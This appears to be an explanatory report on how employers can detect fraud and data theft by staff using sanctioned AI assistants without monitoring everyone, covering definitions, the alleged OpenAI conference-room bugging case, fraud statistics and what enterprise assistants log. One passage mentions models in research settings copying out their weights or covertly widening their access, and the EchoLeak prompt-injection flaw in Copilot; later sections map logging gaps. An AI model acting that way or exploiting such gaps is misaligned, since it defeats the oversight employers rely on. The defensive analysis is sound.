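# Detecting misuse by authorized users of enterprise AI tools without pervasive surveillance

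## What counts as misuse by an authorized user, and what would count as pervasive surveillance?

Many companies now give their staff AI assistants that can search internal files, write documents and act in business software. A few employees may use these tools to commit fraud or steal data, often through requests that look like anyone else's. An employer who wants to catch them could read everyone's conversations with the assistant, or could look for ways to identify them while leaving other employees alone. How well the second approach can work depends partly on what "misuse" and "surveillance" mean.

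An authorized user is a person whose account and permissions the organisation granted, such as an employee or a contractor. Security specialists more often speak of insiders, a wider group. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes former employees and people who only know the firm's pricing. The narrower term fits better here because someone without a working account cannot sign in to the firm's assistant.

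### How a sanctioned assistant works

A sanctioned assistant is an AI tool that the employer has approved and provides through a work account. A typical example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee types a prompt, Copilot searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and adds what it finds to the prompt. A large language model writes an answer from the expanded prompt, and Copilot returns it to the program the employee was using.

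The search reaches only what the employee could already open, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* gives the same rule for ChatGPT's business plans, and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, normally inherits each person's permissions from the services the company connects to it. According to Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, an employee who changes department but keeps the old access may see the former department's data in Copilot's answers. Without an assistant, that employee would have to know which folder to look in to find the data.

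A personal account is an AI account outside the employer's control, whether or not its owner uses it for work. The employer's settings for the sanctioned assistant don't apply to it, although Anthropic lets enterprise customers stop outside Claude accounts from connecting to services on their own domains.

Some assistants also work as agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, files or other software. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agent takes instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes the results, may take some action, and responds. It may repeat this cycle many times before it finishes. Claude, for example, can search a shared drive, send a message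 in the chat program Slack or open a ticket in a project tracker. Administrators can allow each kind of action, block it, or require a person's approval. They could, for instance, let Claude read email but not send it.

Microsoft distinguishes three arrangements for an agent's permissions. An agent may use the user's access for the length of one request, run as an application with a fixed set of permissions, or have its own user identity, with which people share files as they would with a colleague. An agent with its own identity builds up access over time, and unless someone adds safeguards, anyone who can talk to it may receive answers drawn from files they could not open themselves. Anthropic offers something similar in Slack, and its *Give Claude access to your tools* warns administrators that anyone in a channel where a connection applies can use Claude's credential through Claude. It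 recommends a dedicated account with narrow, mostly read-only rights.

A dedicated account makes the agent's activity easy to identify in another system's log, but it does not by itself show which employee asked for the work. When Booth and colleagues released their draft for comment in February 2026, one of their open questions was still how to tie an agent's actions to the human who authorized them.

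### Misuse and what resembles it

Misuse is an authorized user's deliberate use of a sanctioned assistant for a purpose other than the one the organisation granted access for, causing harm to the organisation or to people whose data it holds. Planning a holiday with the work assistant may break a rule, but without such harm it is not misuse. Researchers class it as counterproductive workplace behaviour. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of about 200 works, notes that parts of that category fall outside every definition of insider threat it covers.

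Careless disclosure involves the same people and often the same data, but without the intent. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. A careless employee using an AI assistant might paste a password into a prompt or circulate a generated report without noticing that it contains confidential figures.

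An outsider or a dishonest colleague can use a stolen account to act under an innocent person's name. Researchers call such intruders masqueraders, and they call people who abuse their own access traitors. According to Homoliak and colleagues, the two differ largely in what they know, since traitors use the systems every day and know the security policies, while masqueraders may know far less. A masquerader may therefore reveal himself by behaving differently from the account's owner. One person can also be both, since a traitor may use legitimate access to obtain a colleague's credentials and then do damage from the colleague's account.

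An agent can also make mistakes on its own, such as deleting the wrong files when an employee asks it to tidy a shared folder. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats the model itself as a possible insider, citing research settings in which models tried to copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) or covertly widened their own access. An outsider can also steer an assistant by hiding instructions in material it reads. In EchoLeak, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed, a crafted email could cause Copilot to leak data the victim could access, without the victim knowing.

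All of these can leave much the same trace: a valid account, a permitted file, data in the wrong place. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, the security chief of SailPoint, which sells identity-management software, says it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account when the credentials are legitimate. He has a product to sell, but the difficulty is real, and it matters because each case needs a very different response. Training helps a careless employee but does nothing about a stolen password, and accusing the password's owner of fraud would be a serious injustice.

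Official guidance only partly addresses the misuse of AI assistants. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, while Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) also lists insiders who poison training data, alter a model or expose information through unapproved AI systems. Neither account mentions employees who use an approved assistant to commit fraud.

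Whistle-blowers are hard to classify under any such scheme. Someone who gathers evidence of the employer's own wrongdoing deliberately uses access for a purpose the employer did not intend, and may well harm the employer. Homoliak and colleagues note that standard taxonomies class whistle-blowers as malicious insiders even though they usually act from loyalty to society. Their survey keeps that classification without taking a side on the ethics. A detector built to the employer's definition of misuse would also flag whistle-blowers.

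### Why access control cannot settle the matter

Access control determines whether an account may open a file, and an authorized user who misuses a file usually has permission to open it. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, whose scheme Homoliak and colleagues summarise, compared insiders who get round defences, those who exploit faulty access controls, and those who simply misuse the access they have. He judged simple misuse the hardest to detect. People who steal intellectual property often work with it daily and take it with them when they leave.

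Suppose a sales representative asks the assistant to summarise every contract due for renewal this quarter. She may be preparing for a meeting with her manager or for a job with a competitor. The prompt, the permissions and the files are the same in both cases. Tighter permissions would limit what she could take, but she needs the contracts to do her work.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, worked out how much an auditor can learn about purpose from behaviour alone. They start from US health-privacy rules, which let a physician use a patient's record for some purposes, such as treatment, but not others. The auditor sees what the physician did but not why, and the same act can serve different purposes. So the auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states a case can be in, the actions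 open to the physician, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a score for how well each action serves treatment. The auditor then finds the plans with the highest expected total score, leaving out those with redundant steps. If none of these plans contains what the physician did, the physician did not do it for treatment.

Their example is a specialist who forwards a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-rays by a novel method. He claims he was treating the patient. That claim would fail if the hospital's X-ray already showed what was wrong, because forwarding the record would add nothing to the diagnosis. It would also fail if he sent the record before anyone had taken an X-ray, because the practice would have had nothing to analyse.

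The test can sometimes rule out a permitted purpose, but it cannot confirm one, because an action that fits a permitted purpose may still have had another. It also assumes that people plan rationally, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that someone pursuing several purposes at once complicates the analysis. Office work is even harder to model, because few employers could write down every sensible way to prepare for a sales meeting. In the hospital case, the evidence of purpose came from outside the act itself, from the patient's condition and the order of events. For the sales representative, it would come from whether she had a meeting in her calendar and where the summary went next. An employer who wants to judge purpose therefore needs to know more about the person and the context in which they acted.

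Permissions don't settle whether a particular use is misuse, so employers turn to detection, which means picking out likely misuse from the evidence people's activity leaves. A detector may be a program or a person with a checklist, and either will make mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent users or requests that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse. The base rate is the share of all users or requests that involve misuse. When misuse is rare, a detector that flags only a small fraction of innocent people can still produce a list made up almost entirely of innocent people, so a low false-positive rate does not imply high precision, though people easily confuse the two. Somebody then has to look into what each flagged person was doing, so false alarms intrude on innocent people's privacy and take up investigators' time.

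### What makes surveillance pervasive

Pervasive surveillance is continuous, identifiable monitoring of everyone's content without prior suspicion or a narrow purpose. Content means the text of prompts and answers, along with any uploaded files. Metadata is the record of who used a tool, when, and which files it opened. How close monitoring comes to pervasive surveillance depends on how many people it covers, how continuously it runs, whether it captures content or only metadata, whether it identifies people, and what else the employer may do with the data.

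*Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes systematic monitoring, which routinely covers all workers or whole groups, from occasional monitoring, a short-term response to a specific need, such as a camera installed after a suspected theft. One of its examples shows how a problem with a few workers can easily lead an employer to monitor many. A few remote workers start later than their timesheets show, and the employer responds by rolling out automatic webcam images that senior managers can view. The ICO considers this likely to break the law because the employer could have checked log-in times instead.

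The content monitored matters even when coverage stays the same. In another pair of the ICO's examples, a bank that monitors every worker's transactions for fraud collects no especially sensitive personal data, while a bank that monitors all email for the same reason may pick up messages to a union representative or to occupational health staff. Conversations with an AI assistant are more like the email, because employees may ask how to word a grievance or a request for sick leave.

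Identifiability depends on who can link a record to a name. A weekly count of prompts per department identifies hardly anyone unless the department is very small, such as one with two people. The ICO warns of "function creep", the gradual use of data beyond its original purpose. In its example, an employer that collects data on office network connections to check whether there are enough desks should not reuse it to judge performance without a new legal basis and justification.

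Three common practices test the definition.

| | Log opened only on suspicion | Automatic scan for card numbers | Manager who browses prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone recorded, few read | Everyone | One team |
| Continuity | Constant recording, rare reading | Constant | Whenever the manager likes |
| Content or metadata | Content | Content, read by software | Content, read by a person |
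| Identifiable | Yes | On a match | Yes |
| Other uses | Depends on the access rules | Few, if only matches leave a record | Anything the manager remembers |

The log falls outside the definition of pervasive surveillance only because an investigator must show grounds before opening one person's record. The company already holds everything that pervasive surveillance would need, so this requirement offers little protection if it is vague or if the people who want to read the log also decide whether they may. The company also needs a separate justification for storing the log, because the ICO tells employers not to keep monitoring data just in case a use for it turns up.

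The card-number scan is the mildest of the three, even though it processes everyone's content all the time, because it looks for only one pattern and a prompt without that pattern need never reach a human reader. It could become more intrusive if the list of patterns changed. The same software could search for "union", "lawyer" or "resignation", and employees would have no way to notice the change.

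The manager monitors the fewest people and may look only occasionally, but this is the case employees would most readily call spying. A single idle look is an intrusion rather than pervasive surveillance. If the manager browses habitually, though, he or she is monitoring the team's content in identifiable form, with no suspicion and no set purpose, and it makes little difference to the team that the next department is not monitored. The definition's "everyone" therefore has to mean everyone whose content the watcher can see, much as the ICO counts the routine monitoring of a group as systematic.

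## How do employees misuse sanctioned assistants, and how common is it?

Most ways of misusing a sanctioned assistant are older kinds of workplace dishonesty, such as snooping in files, forging receipts and planning thefts. An assistant makes them faster and lets more of the work pass as ordinary requests. Few documented cases involve an assistant so far, so some of the examples below come from older workplace software.

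### The main forms

The simplest misuse is searching for information the employee isn't meant to see. A sanctioned assistant also searches folders that somebody shared with the whole company years ago and forgot about. An employee who wants to know about planned redundancies, a colleague's pay or the terms of an unannounced acquisition can ask in plain words and let the assistant find the file.

Employees have also misused ordinary workplace search. In March 2025 the payroll-software company Rippling sued its competitor Deel, alleging that a manager in Rippling's Dublin office had searched the company's Slack messages for Deel's name many times a day and passed on what he found. The manager later admitted in an Irish court affidavit that he had spied for Deel for money, while Deel denied wrongdoing. He used his own work account, and his permissions allowed the searches. Rippling confirmed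 its suspicion by setting a trap with a Slack channel that only someone with information from Deel's leadership would have known to look for.

Employees can also use an assistant to change data before taking it away. It can summarise a contract, translate a design document or turn a customer list into a few paragraphs of prose. The result may be just as valuable commercially but lack the file name, confidentiality label and wording that security software most easily recognises. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, did something similar by hand. According to US prosecutors, he copied material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. An assistant could rewrite such material in seconds, though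 nobody alleged that Ding used one.

False documents are the form of misuse most closely tied to generative AI. An employee can ask an assistant for a realistic restaurant receipt or a record of an inspection that never happened. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none the year before. The figure, reported in October 2025, covers only detected fakes among one vendor's customers, and it doesn't show which tools the employees used.

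Employees who fake receipts have little reason to use the company's assistant, because a fake lunch bill needs no internal information and a personal account on a phone will do. But a false supplier invoice is more convincing if it matches a real purchase order, uses the supplier's usual layout and stays under the amount that triggers a second approval. The sanctioned assistant can provide the information needed for all three. If it is also an agent that can write to the accounting system, a dishonest employee could have it change the records as well.

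An employee may also plan wrongdoing by asking an assistant routine questions, such as who approves payments when the finance director is away or when the auditors visit. New employees often ask such things, and the answers need not be confidential. Whether a monitor can recognise a harmful plan spread over many harmless requests is a separate technical problem, but one criminal case illustrates what such questions may look like in practice.

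### The OpenAI recording-device case

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device hidden in one of the company's conference rooms. He has pleaded not guilty and the case has not been tried, so most of what follows is allegation.

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article based on court documents, about six weeks before the events that led to his arrest he asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and which hosted high-level meetings. One prompt read, "How about external partners, where would those usually meet with." *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that he asked about building addresses and calendars.

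The agent was a sanctioned assistant, and these were ordinary questions that anyone organising a client visit might ask. Prosecutors say he chose a room that only executives and their assistants could reserve, but asking where important meetings take place is not an attempt to enter one.

The prompts about the device itself came from a separate chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used that account to develop what one prompt called "a continuous audio recorder". Further prompts asked for live listening, an encrypted memory card and a second unit that would start recording when it detected speech. Gioino reports that investigators tied the account to Alfozan because it referred to his personal chatbot account and shared unique identifiers and internet addresses with it. The complaint does not charge his wife, and the court documents do not name the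 chatbot.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it on about 28 September. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the card, but nobody could recover or decrypt any file on it, so investigators could not tell from the card whether the device had captured a conversation.

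The evidence from logs and cameras came after that discovery. In a statement carried by ABC News, OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and its origin, and had identified the employee who planted it. It did not say which records the models examined. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan nearby on ten days in September, according to Gioino, or on about half a dozen occasions, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's firmware (the software that runs on the board), he was near the room from 2:18 p.m. until 6:30 p.m.

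OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Staff had found the device five days earlier, although some later reports, including Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), say the footage shows him planting it. Also on 5 October, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board inside, and removed the board. After collecting the bag, he sent the company a list of items he said somebody had stolen from it, which included cash, headphones and a power bank but not the board.

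FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. OpenAI said at the time that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

#### What the prompts could have told the employer

Nobody outside the company and the investigation appears to know whether the room questions put to the internal agent raised an alert before anyone looked behind the television. Fortune asked OpenAI, which had not answered when Gioino's article appeared. The questions may have triggered nothing, or an alert that an analyst reasonably closed. It is also unclear whether the agent's logs helped identify Alfozan or only added background once he was a suspect.

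The evidence lay in several places, and an employer reading every prompt to its own assistant would have seen only part of it.

| Evidence | Where it lay | Could an employer have seen it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about rooms and calendars | Sanctioned assistant | Yes, if it kept the logs and someone or something examined them |
| Prompts about building a recorder | Personal account linked to his wife | Not through its workplace tools |
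| Time spent near the room | Office cameras | Yes, if someone reviewed the footage |
| The device | Behind a television | Yes, by searching the room |

OpenAI is an unusual employer because it also runs a public chatbot. If the account linked to Alfozan's wife was a ChatGPT account, OpenAI held those prompts on its own servers. Almost no other employer would have such records. An insurance company or a hospital cannot see the chatbot account of an employee's relative, and giving it access would mean monitoring people who do not work there.

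According to the prosecution, then, the innocent-looking questions went to the sanctioned assistant and the incriminating ones went elsewhere. This is only one case, and the questions may have been split simply because the work assistant had information about meeting rooms, while any chatbot could help with electronics. But an employee who means to do harm has an incentive to split questions this way, and that incentive would grow if the company read its logs more closely.

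#### Where the case stands

Prosecutors have treated the case as possible espionage, while the defence disputes the motive and the risk that Alfozan will flee. On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered him to remain in detention after hearing that he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, his country of citizenship. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a family stay during his paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He entered his plea on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

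On 24 November the same judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence motion had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

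Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that they accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. According to Focal News, the government's case also includes dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had allegedly sorted by date and content. These recordings presumably did not come from the card behind the television, which had yielded no readable files. If the allegation is true, AI also helped him process what he had taken, though Focal News does not identify the tool. In a motion of 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. The court was due to hear the motion on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

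### How common is misuse?

Nobody has published a reliable count of authorized users who deliberately misuse a sanctioned assistant. Calculating a base rate requires the number of misusers and the size of the user group they came from. Companies can usually count their users, but they know only about the misusers they caught, and they have good reasons to handle many of those cases quietly.

The best-known figures on workplace fraud have this limitation. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report, *Occupational Fraud*, drew on 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. The median loss was $145,000, and a typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips led to detection in 43% of the cases, far more than any other method.

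These numbers measure the cost of detected fraud. They don't show what share of employees commit fraud, because the survey collects cases and has no matching population of honest workers. The same report's widely repeated estimate that a typical organisation loses 5% of revenue to fraud each year is the examiners' own judgement. They know the field well, but they spend their careers on fraud cases, and nobody measured the undetected fraud.

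Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers data theft, using incidents contributed by investigators, insurers and public agencies. It separates "privilege misuse", mostly deliberate abuse of legitimate access, from "miscellaneous errors", such as sending a file to the wrong person. In the 2025 edition, misuse accounted for about 6% of confirmed breaches and errors for about 12%, so errors were more common even among breaches serious enough for someone to investigate and report. Rules that require companies to report lost personal data probably bring more errors into the record, while the theft of a sales plan may never be reported.

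According to the same edition, about 15% of employees routinely used generative AI on their work devices, and 72% of those accounts were under non-corporate email addresses. This suggests that when the data was collected, much AI use at work took place in personal accounts, which a sanctioned assistant's logs don't cover. The figures don't measure how many of these employees meant harm.

#### Why sensitive uploads are a poor measure

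Press reports on employees and AI more often cite the share of prompts that contain sensitive data. Many of these figures come from companies that sell software to stop such uploads. Harmonic Security, for example, examined tens of thousands of prompts from the last quarter of 2024 and reported that 8.5% contained potentially sensitive data. In 2023, the security company Cyberhaven reported that 11% of the data employees pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. That figure is a share of pasted data rather than of prompts, so the two percentages do not show a fall.

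Both vendors have an interest in reporting a large number. Their counts may well be accurate, but they include uploads made for ordinary work. A support worker who pastes in a customer's complaint to draft a polite reply has made a sensitive upload, and so has an engineer who asks why a piece of confidential code won't run. Software that detects a customer's name or a block of code can't detect what the employee intends to do with the answer.

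Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each send 20 prompts a day, and 8.5% of those prompts contain sensitive data. That makes 8,500 sensitive prompts a day. If five employees are stealing data and each sends ten of those prompts, they account for 50 of the 8,500, or about 0.6%. If five more employees started stealing at the same rate, the daily total would rise to 8,550, too small a change to notice. A training course that cut careless uploads by a tenth would lower the total by 845, and the company might conclude that its insider problem was shrinking even though the number of thieves had doubled.

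Upload counts also miss much of the misuse that matters here, because they measure data going from the employee to the AI tool. That flow is a serious concern when the tool belongs to an outside company that the employer has not approved, but with a sanctioned assistant, the employer has usually agreed that company data may go in. A thief using a sanctioned assistant takes data out, by asking for a summary and then moving it elsewhere. The questions that Alfozan allegedly put to OpenAI's agent would hardly have added to a count of sensitive uploads, since a request for a room that seats six contains nothing confidential.

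Employers therefore have to choose a detector without knowing how many employees misuse the assistant. The available figures suggest that deliberate misuse is much rarer than carelessness, but they don't show whether a company has one misuser per thousand employees or one per ten thousand. If the false-positive rate is fixed, a detector could put roughly ten times as many innocent people under suspicion for each real case at the second company as at the first.

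## What do enterprise AI tools record, and who can read it?

An employer can find misusers only through existing records. Enterprise assistants create many records but spread them over several systems, and the easiest to collect show the least about why someone did something.

### The trail of one request

A sales representative whose company uses Microsoft 365 Copilot might ask it to summarize every contract due for renewal this quarter.

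When she signs in, the company's identity system logs her account, the time and usually her device and network address. Some assistants also keep their own sign-in record. In ChatGPT Enterprise, it includes her email address, approximate city and a technical fingerprint of the software she connected with, according to documentation from Elastic, which sells log-search software. These details could help an investigator spot a masquerader who has her password, but they don't show why she wants the contracts.

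When she sends the prompt, Copilot creates an audit record. According to Microsoft, the record lists the user, the time, the program she was working in, and the files, emails and other resources Copilot opened to answer her. It can also show each file's name, location and confidentiality label, whether Copilot read or changed the file, and whether a policy blocked the attempt. For the prompt and the answer, it contains only an ID number and a few flags, including one for attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. A Microsoft training module describes this part of the record as showing prompts and responses, but the example in the reference documentation contains no text from either. An investigator might learn that Copilot opened 40 contracts for her at ten past four, but not whether she asked for renewal dates or for each customer's discount.

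The table in which security analysts search for Copilot activity holds only metadata, according to *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. To read the text of the prompts and answers, analysts have to open Activity Explorer in Purview, Microsoft's compliance suite, and they need the right permissions there.

If she gives the job to an agent, the audit record also includes the agent's name, ID and version. Any other system the agent uses, such as a customer database, keeps its own log of what the agent did there.

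Microsoft has a record type for users who copy or export Copilot's output, but any record of what she does with the summary after that is in other systems. If she emails it, the mail system logs the message. If she saves it to a USB stick, only monitoring software on her laptop would record that, and if she photographs the screen, no system records it.

An investigator can learn the most about a user's purpose from the prompt and from where the data went afterward. An employee who asks for a summary may state her purpose in the prompt, for example by mentioning Thursday's meeting with her manager, but a careful thief could mention the same meeting. The summary's destination is harder to fake, and it is metadata, so an investigator can discover, without reading any conversations, that she sent a file to a private address.

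To use that evidence, the company has to match the assistant's log with its other logs, usually in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many sources into one searchable store. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists the details in Claude's records that a SIEM can match: a permanent user ID, the email address, the network address, the software used and the time.

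### How four products compare

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep an activity log that mostly leaves out the text of conversations, and each offers a separate way to read at least some of them. The table summarizes the vendors' documentation as of late 2026.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise | Gemini in Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | User, time, program, files and messages opened | Sign-ins, administrative changes, use of connected apps | Sign-ins, new chats, file uploads, administrative changes | User, action, program, device; separate entries for Drive files and Gmail messages opened |
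| Conversation content | Yes, in Purview's Activity Explorer | Yes, through the Compliance Platform | Yes, through the Compliance API | Yes for the Gemini app, in Google Vault; Vault's retention rules exclude Gemini inside Docs and Gmail |
| Who can grant access to content | Administrators who assign Purview roles | Workspace owners | The Primary Owner, or an Owner for their own organisation | Administrators who assign Vault privileges |
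| Retention | Audit records: 180 days by default | Compliance logs: 30 days. Chats: indefinite by default, or a set period of at least 90 days | Activity: 6 years. Chats: indefinite by default, unless the user deletes them | Logs: 6 months. Gemini app chats: 18 months by default |
| Agents | Agent's name, ID and version | Separate logs for workspace agents and for Codex, the coding agent | Transcripts of many agent sessions, including tool calls | A log for Workspace Studio, Google's agent builder |

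Copilot's audit records need no extra setup if the company already has auditing on. Claude's Activity Feed starts only when the Primary Owner, the most senior administrator, turns on the Compliance API, an interface through which other software can collect records. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the feed cannot recover events from before that point or from any period when the interface was off. The same applies to transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, according to Anthropic's *Visibility*. A company that turns the interface on only after it suspects someone will lack much of the history it wants. It could still read chats the suspect has not deleted, and a separate audit-log export from Anthropic goes back 180 days. That export leaves out the titles and contents of chats, but its list of recorded events includes the new name when someone renames a conversation,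 so it can still reveal a title such as "grievance against my manager".

In Google Workspace, the main Gemini log records the kind of action, such as conversation, generation or summarising. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists no field for the prompt. Since 2024, the Drive log has also included an entry for each file Gemini reads to answer a question (Google, 2024). Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced similar entries for emails, with Gemini named as the application. If the sales representative put her question to Gemini, the Drive log might gain 40 entries in a few seconds. An investigator who overlooked the application name could mistake her one question for a rapid search through the company's contracts.

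Administrators can search and export Gemini app conversations by user and date in Vault, Google's tool for legal searches (Google, 2025). In June 2026, Google added retention rules and legal holds for these conversations (Google, 2026). The rules and holds don't apply to Gemini's writing help inside Gmail or Docs, so the same question may leave a different record depending on where the employee types it. Newer products may also start without a log. Google began rolling out audit logs for Gemini Notebook, its research tool formerly called NotebookLM, only in September 2026.

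### Who can open the conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate permission to read activity events from permission to read conversations. According to OpenAI, only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages in ChatGPT Enterprise, while ordinary administrators can grant access to individual categories such as sign-in or app logs. Anthropic attaches permissions to the digital keys that other software uses to collect data. Anthropic's *Set up the Compliance API* describes one permission for the Activity Feed and another for chats, files and session transcripts, and a key's permissions are fixed once it is created. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* adds that people with the Admin role cannot see the settings page.

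Some activity logs contain content, which weakens this separation. According to Elastic, ChatGPT's app log includes the request sent to a connected app and any results returned. If the sales representative asks ChatGPT to search a connected document store, her search terms and parts of the contracts could end up in a log that an administrator can give others access to without the owner's approval. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that individual logs may hold sensitive information. It also tells owners to check a key's permissions and expiry date before creating it, because a new key can default to full permissions and no expiry date.

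Once a company copies data out of an AI product, the permissions set in that product no longer protect the copy. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of outside companies whose tools can receive Claude data. Some of these tools use only the activity events, while others check every conversation against the customer's policies. Elastic's product can put ChatGPT sign-ins and full conversations into the same searchable system. Unless the employer sets new restrictions there, an analyst hired to investigate failed log-ins could also read a colleague's questions about sick leave. An employer that wants conversations read only in real investigations should keep them out of its general log store.

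Employees may not know how much their employer can read. Until May 2026, OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms stated that within an organisation "only end users can view their conversations", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the new wording, workspace administrators can view, export and delete them. Companies could already do much of this, because OpenAI offered a way to export conversations before the wording changed. Employees can lock a chat with a PIN, but it can still be exported through the Compliance Platform.

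Anthropic and Google also log some of the access to these records. Claude's Activity Feed records each query to the compliance data and the key used, but it won't show which investigator was reading if several share a key. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a retention period of six months for most Workspace logs and an indefinite one for Vault's own log. An employer could use such logs to check whether investigators open only the conversations they have grounds to read.

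### Where the record runs out

#### Personal accounts and work on the employee's machine

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* advises employees to use a personal account for anything they want to keep outside their organisation's control. This is sensible advice for someone with a medical question, but someone planning a fraud can also follow it. A workspace owner can block switching between work and personal accounts within ChatGPT, though an employee can still use a personal account on a phone.

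Agents that run on an employee's laptop leave a partial record. Anthropic captures local sessions of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and Claude Code, which writes and runs software, as requests reach its servers. The transcript includes what the employee asked, which tools Claude called and what those tools returned. It omits anything on the laptop that never reaches Anthropic, such as a file Claude did not read or a copy the employee later made by hand. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders.

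Programmers can leave a larger gap in the records because Claude Code can run with an API key, a credential meant for software, instead of an employee's work sign-in. Anthropic's compliance interface has no transcripts of those sessions or of sessions that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI's compliance exports also omit Codex sessions that use an API key. Software engineers are the employees most likely to have such a key, and they often have access to the company's source code too.

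#### Deletion and short retention

When a Claude Enterprise user deletes a chat, the employer can no longer read its text, though the compliance interface still lists the chat and when the user deleted it. ChatGPT removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately, and, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI permanently deletes it within 30 days in most cases. Some files uploaded in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can expire after 48 hours.

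Google gives employers more control. If a Google Vault rule or hold covers a Gemini app conversation, Vault administrators can still see it after the employee deletes it. Android Authority's *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail* reports that employers can also turn off temporary chats and stop employees from deleting conversations.

With the other products, a company can guard against deletion by exporting conversations as they happen. But it cannot know in advance whose chats it will need, so it has to copy everyone's. The resulting archive could be used for pervasive surveillance and would be a tempting target for data thieves.

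Retention matters because investigations often start late. The typical fraud in the examiners' survey ran undetected for 12 months. Unless the company had saved copies, Microsoft's 180 days and Google's six months of records would cover only the second half of that period, and OpenAI's 30-day compliance logs would cover only the last month. Anthropic's six years would cover all of it if the Activity Feed was on from the start. The law may require a company to keep some of these records longer or delete others sooner.

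Chats can last longer than the logs. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise chats indefinitely by default, unless the user deletes them or the workspace sets a shorter period. The default also covers people who have left, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. This helps when a company learns of data theft only after the employee responsible has left.

#### Delays

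Most of these logs arrive within minutes. Claude's activity events become available within a minute, Google's Gemini events usually within a couple of minutes, and OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a delay of minutes. This is fast enough for an investigation but may be too slow to stop someone from copying an answer.

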